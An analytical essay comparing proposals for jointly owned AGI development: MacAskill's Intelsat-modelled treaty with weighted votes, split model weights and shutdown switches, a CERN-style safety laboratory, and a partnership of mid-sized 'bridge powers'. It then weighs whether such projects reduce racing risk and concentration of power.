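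The table compares two existing models for joint ownership with the proposals that draw on them. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat began as an international consortium for communications satellites.

| Project | Members | Contributions | Votes | Benefits | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, from 1964 | United States and allies at first, later more than 100 countries | Capital, later in line with use | Weighted by investment | Satellite links and a return on capital | Ordinary commercial protection |
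| MacAskill's AGI project | Nine founders; other countries and large companies may join | Capital, services or products | Weighted by equity; two-thirds for major decisions | Profits, chips and influence; some profits for non-members | Split model weights, off switches, data centres in several countries |
| CERN | About 25 states, nearly all European | In line with national income | One per state | Shared facilities and published results | Civilian research, little secrecy |
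| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized economies, not yet named | Money, computing, data or talent | For the founders to settle | Guaranteed access and licences | Computing within member states where possible |

### MacAskill's project and its satellite model

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most detailed plan in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He presents the plan as a work in progress and says he is probably wrong about many of the details.

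The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and inspectors would check that the model could not significantly automate AI research.

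The United States would own 52% of the project and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that had not broken the training limit or attacked a member. Half of that 10% would be divided equally and half by population. Other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

On ordinary questions the United States could outvote everyone else combined. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to change the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but his draft treaty text omits this condition.

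The omission could matter a great deal. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, only 78 points would carry votes, and the United States' 52 would be exactly two-thirds of them. If the rule counted only voting shares, the United States could then make every major decision alone. The founders' consent would be the main protection against American control, so any real treaty would need to include it.

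The plan offers outsiders more than most proposals do. If the project earned a hypothetical $1 trillion a year in profit, countries in good standing would share 10% of it, or $100 billion. Rwanda would receive roughly $350 million, more than 2% of its GDP, mostly from the part divided equally. Countries in good standing could also buy access to some models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade.

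For security, half of the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part. With a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, a set number of holders must combine their parts to recover the whole.

This would make it harder for one government to steal a stored model. It offers less protection once the model is running, because the chips then need the weights in usable form. If the US government seized an American data centre during a crisis, its partners might have only the shutdown switch to rely on. MacAskill concedes that the United States might reject the switches too. Each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

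MacAskill took much of this design from Intelsat, a satellite consortium that began in 1964 under interim agreements. An American company, Comsat, held about 61% of the shares and managed the system. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973, and the American share fell as other countries used the satellites more. The arrangement gave the United States a reason to share a technology it dominated, and gave its partners a growing stake. MacAskill would also start with an interim agreement, and have members negotiate a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

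The comparison with Intelsat is weakest at that point. In the early 1970s the United States still needed other countries to build ground stations and buy satellite services. A country with a controlling share in AGI might need its partners for very little after five years, leaving them almost nothing to bargain with. The founders would do better to settle the permanent voting rules before the system exists. Intelsat also left room for a competitor. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own network, Intersputnik, in 1971 without threatening any country's survival.

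MacAskill thinks the United States might agree to all this to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. The other founders could also threaten to withhold equipment or build their own AGI. He argues that the threats need not be very convincing, because the plan asks little of the United States. He is probably right about the votes, but his argument is less persuasive for the shutdown switches, which would let the Dutch or New Zealand prime minister turn off American data centres.

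### Research on the CERN model

CERN's members pay in proportion to national income, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total. Each state has one vote on the governing council regardless of its contribution, so a small state has more formal influence at CERN than it would in MacAskill's project. CERN also does no military work and publishes its results.

Forethought uses "CERN for AI" to mean a joint research effort on safety alone, while others use it to mean a public laboratory that would also build frontier models. CERN's rules suit safety research well. Members could publish new alignment methods for every developer to use, and they could give each state an equal vote because no member would gain dangerous power over the others.

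The rules suit a frontier laboratory much less. If it published its models, anyone could remove their safeguards, and if it kept them secret, it would lose the openness that makes CERN easy to trust. The largest contributors would also be reluctant to let countries that paid almost nothing decide when to release a system worth billions. But a safety laboratory would depend on companies or a government for access to the powerful models it studied. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could withdraw that access whenever the research became inconvenient.

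### A partnership of bridge powers

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes Bengio, want mid-sized economies to build frontier models without the United States or China. They call these countries "bridge powers" because they have substantial talent, data and computing but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. The group's main concern is dependence, since a country that relies on American or Chinese models can lose access to them, and one that avoids those models may fall behind.

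In *Access is Not Safety*, a post for Uppsala University, memo contributors Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey apply the idea to Sweden. They point out that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO had been able to use Anthropic's Mythos 5 for only ten days when the June export-control order cut them off. They suggest that a few countries start small, each contributing what it has. Sweden could offer low-carbon electricity, researchers, and its technology and finance industries, while others could provide more computing power or specialised data.

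Such a partnership would need a way to compare these contributions. Governments that supply cheap electricity or lend scientists will each want their own contribution valued highly. The valuation could also affect access to the models, because Abecassis and colleagues suggest licensing them either in proportion to what members contribute or equally to all members. Equal licences would appeal to small members but give them a reason to contribute as little as possible. Proportional licences would encourage larger contributions but leave the smallest members nearly as dependent as before, though on different countries.

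The memo leaves the voting rule to the founding members, but recommends managers who can act quickly under government supervision. It suggests a few core sites, with some computing spread across borders. Members would avoid renting computers from foreign companies over the long term, since a foreign owner could cut off the service or tamper with a model.

Whether bridge powers could reach the frontier depends on how expensive it becomes. The memo projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. But it also cites much higher estimates. It projects about $1.15 billion for a training run in 2026, while Amodei had expected between $5 billion and $10 billion. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

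In response, the memo argues that clever methods can make up for having less money, as they did for DeepSeek, and that many leading researchers could be persuaded to return to their home countries. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure makes the plan look more promising than it is, because it includes people who left for California long ago and may want to stay there.

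Computing power is the hardest resource to replace. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say Europe has about a tenth as much operating AI computing power as the United States, and expect the gap to remain large through 2030. New techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, but nobody has shown that the most attractive ones work at the scale of the largest models. Most of the chips would also come from American companies, so the US government could still slow the project.

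### Whether joint development helps with control

Critics can object that the world already has too many frontier developers. In the earlier illustration of five developers, each with a 2% chance of a catastrophic failure per year, adding a sixth would raise the combined annual risk from about 9.6% to about 11.4%.

Advocates of a partnership reply that its members would have less reason to hurry than private companies do. Abecassis and colleagues hope that the partnership would make models more trustworthy and push other developers to compete on safety. In the illustration, it would have to cut each of the other five developers' risk from 2% to about 1.6% to cancel out the risk it added. Publishing a good alignment method might achieve that. But Abecassis and colleagues also promise members stronger militaries and hope to reach or even surpass the frontier, which would give the partnership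 some reasons to hurry. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are more careful, and say that joint ownership does not make a project "safety-leaning by default".

The partnership might also help with control by training engineers who could later check American and Chinese data centres. A country that has never trained a frontier model will find it difficult to inspect one. But the engineers could learn much of what they need on smaller models, without the partnership trying to match the leaders.

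Countries can also share AI without creating another frontier developer. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* praises a nonprofit service that gives people worldwide access to open-source models such as Apertus. But they too want middle powers to pool their resources and close the gap with the leading models, because access to someone else's finished model gives a country no say in how the next one is made.

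MacAskill's project would leave fewer developers racing within its member countries, because those countries would ban frontier training outside it, but the race with China would remain. Forethought lists the risk of racing or conflict with China as a disadvantage compared with a project led by the UN. MacAskill would invite China to invest, but even if it bought all 23 percentage points on sale, it would not have the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. To join, it would also have to stop its own companies from training frontier models without approval from a body with an American majority. China would probably refuse, and might then see the project as an attempt at American dominance and be tempted to sabotage it.

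The concern about concentrated power is harder to judge, because it depends on what would happen without the project. A project that gives eight partners a say over major decisions would be better than the US government building AGI by itself. But a project with a monopoly would be more dangerous than several regulated companies sharing the market, because whoever captured it would have no competitor. MacAskill lists the concentration of power among his main hesitations. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because he now thinks companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

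MacAskill's replies depend on the partners being willing to use their powers. He expects the founders to insist on checks that a single government would not impose on itself, because each would fear being dominated by the others. Members would also bar the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. These are good rules, but Canada or Japan would have to enforce them against the country that protects it militarily, and decades of alliance politics suggest that either would hesitate.

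A partnership of bridge powers would spread power among more states, but it would also create another frontier project. Its members could limit the added risk by committing in the founding agreement to open their data centres to inspection from the first day, and to stop large training runs whenever the United States and China verifiably did the same. They would find it much easier to agree to stop before they had spent €20 billion than after.
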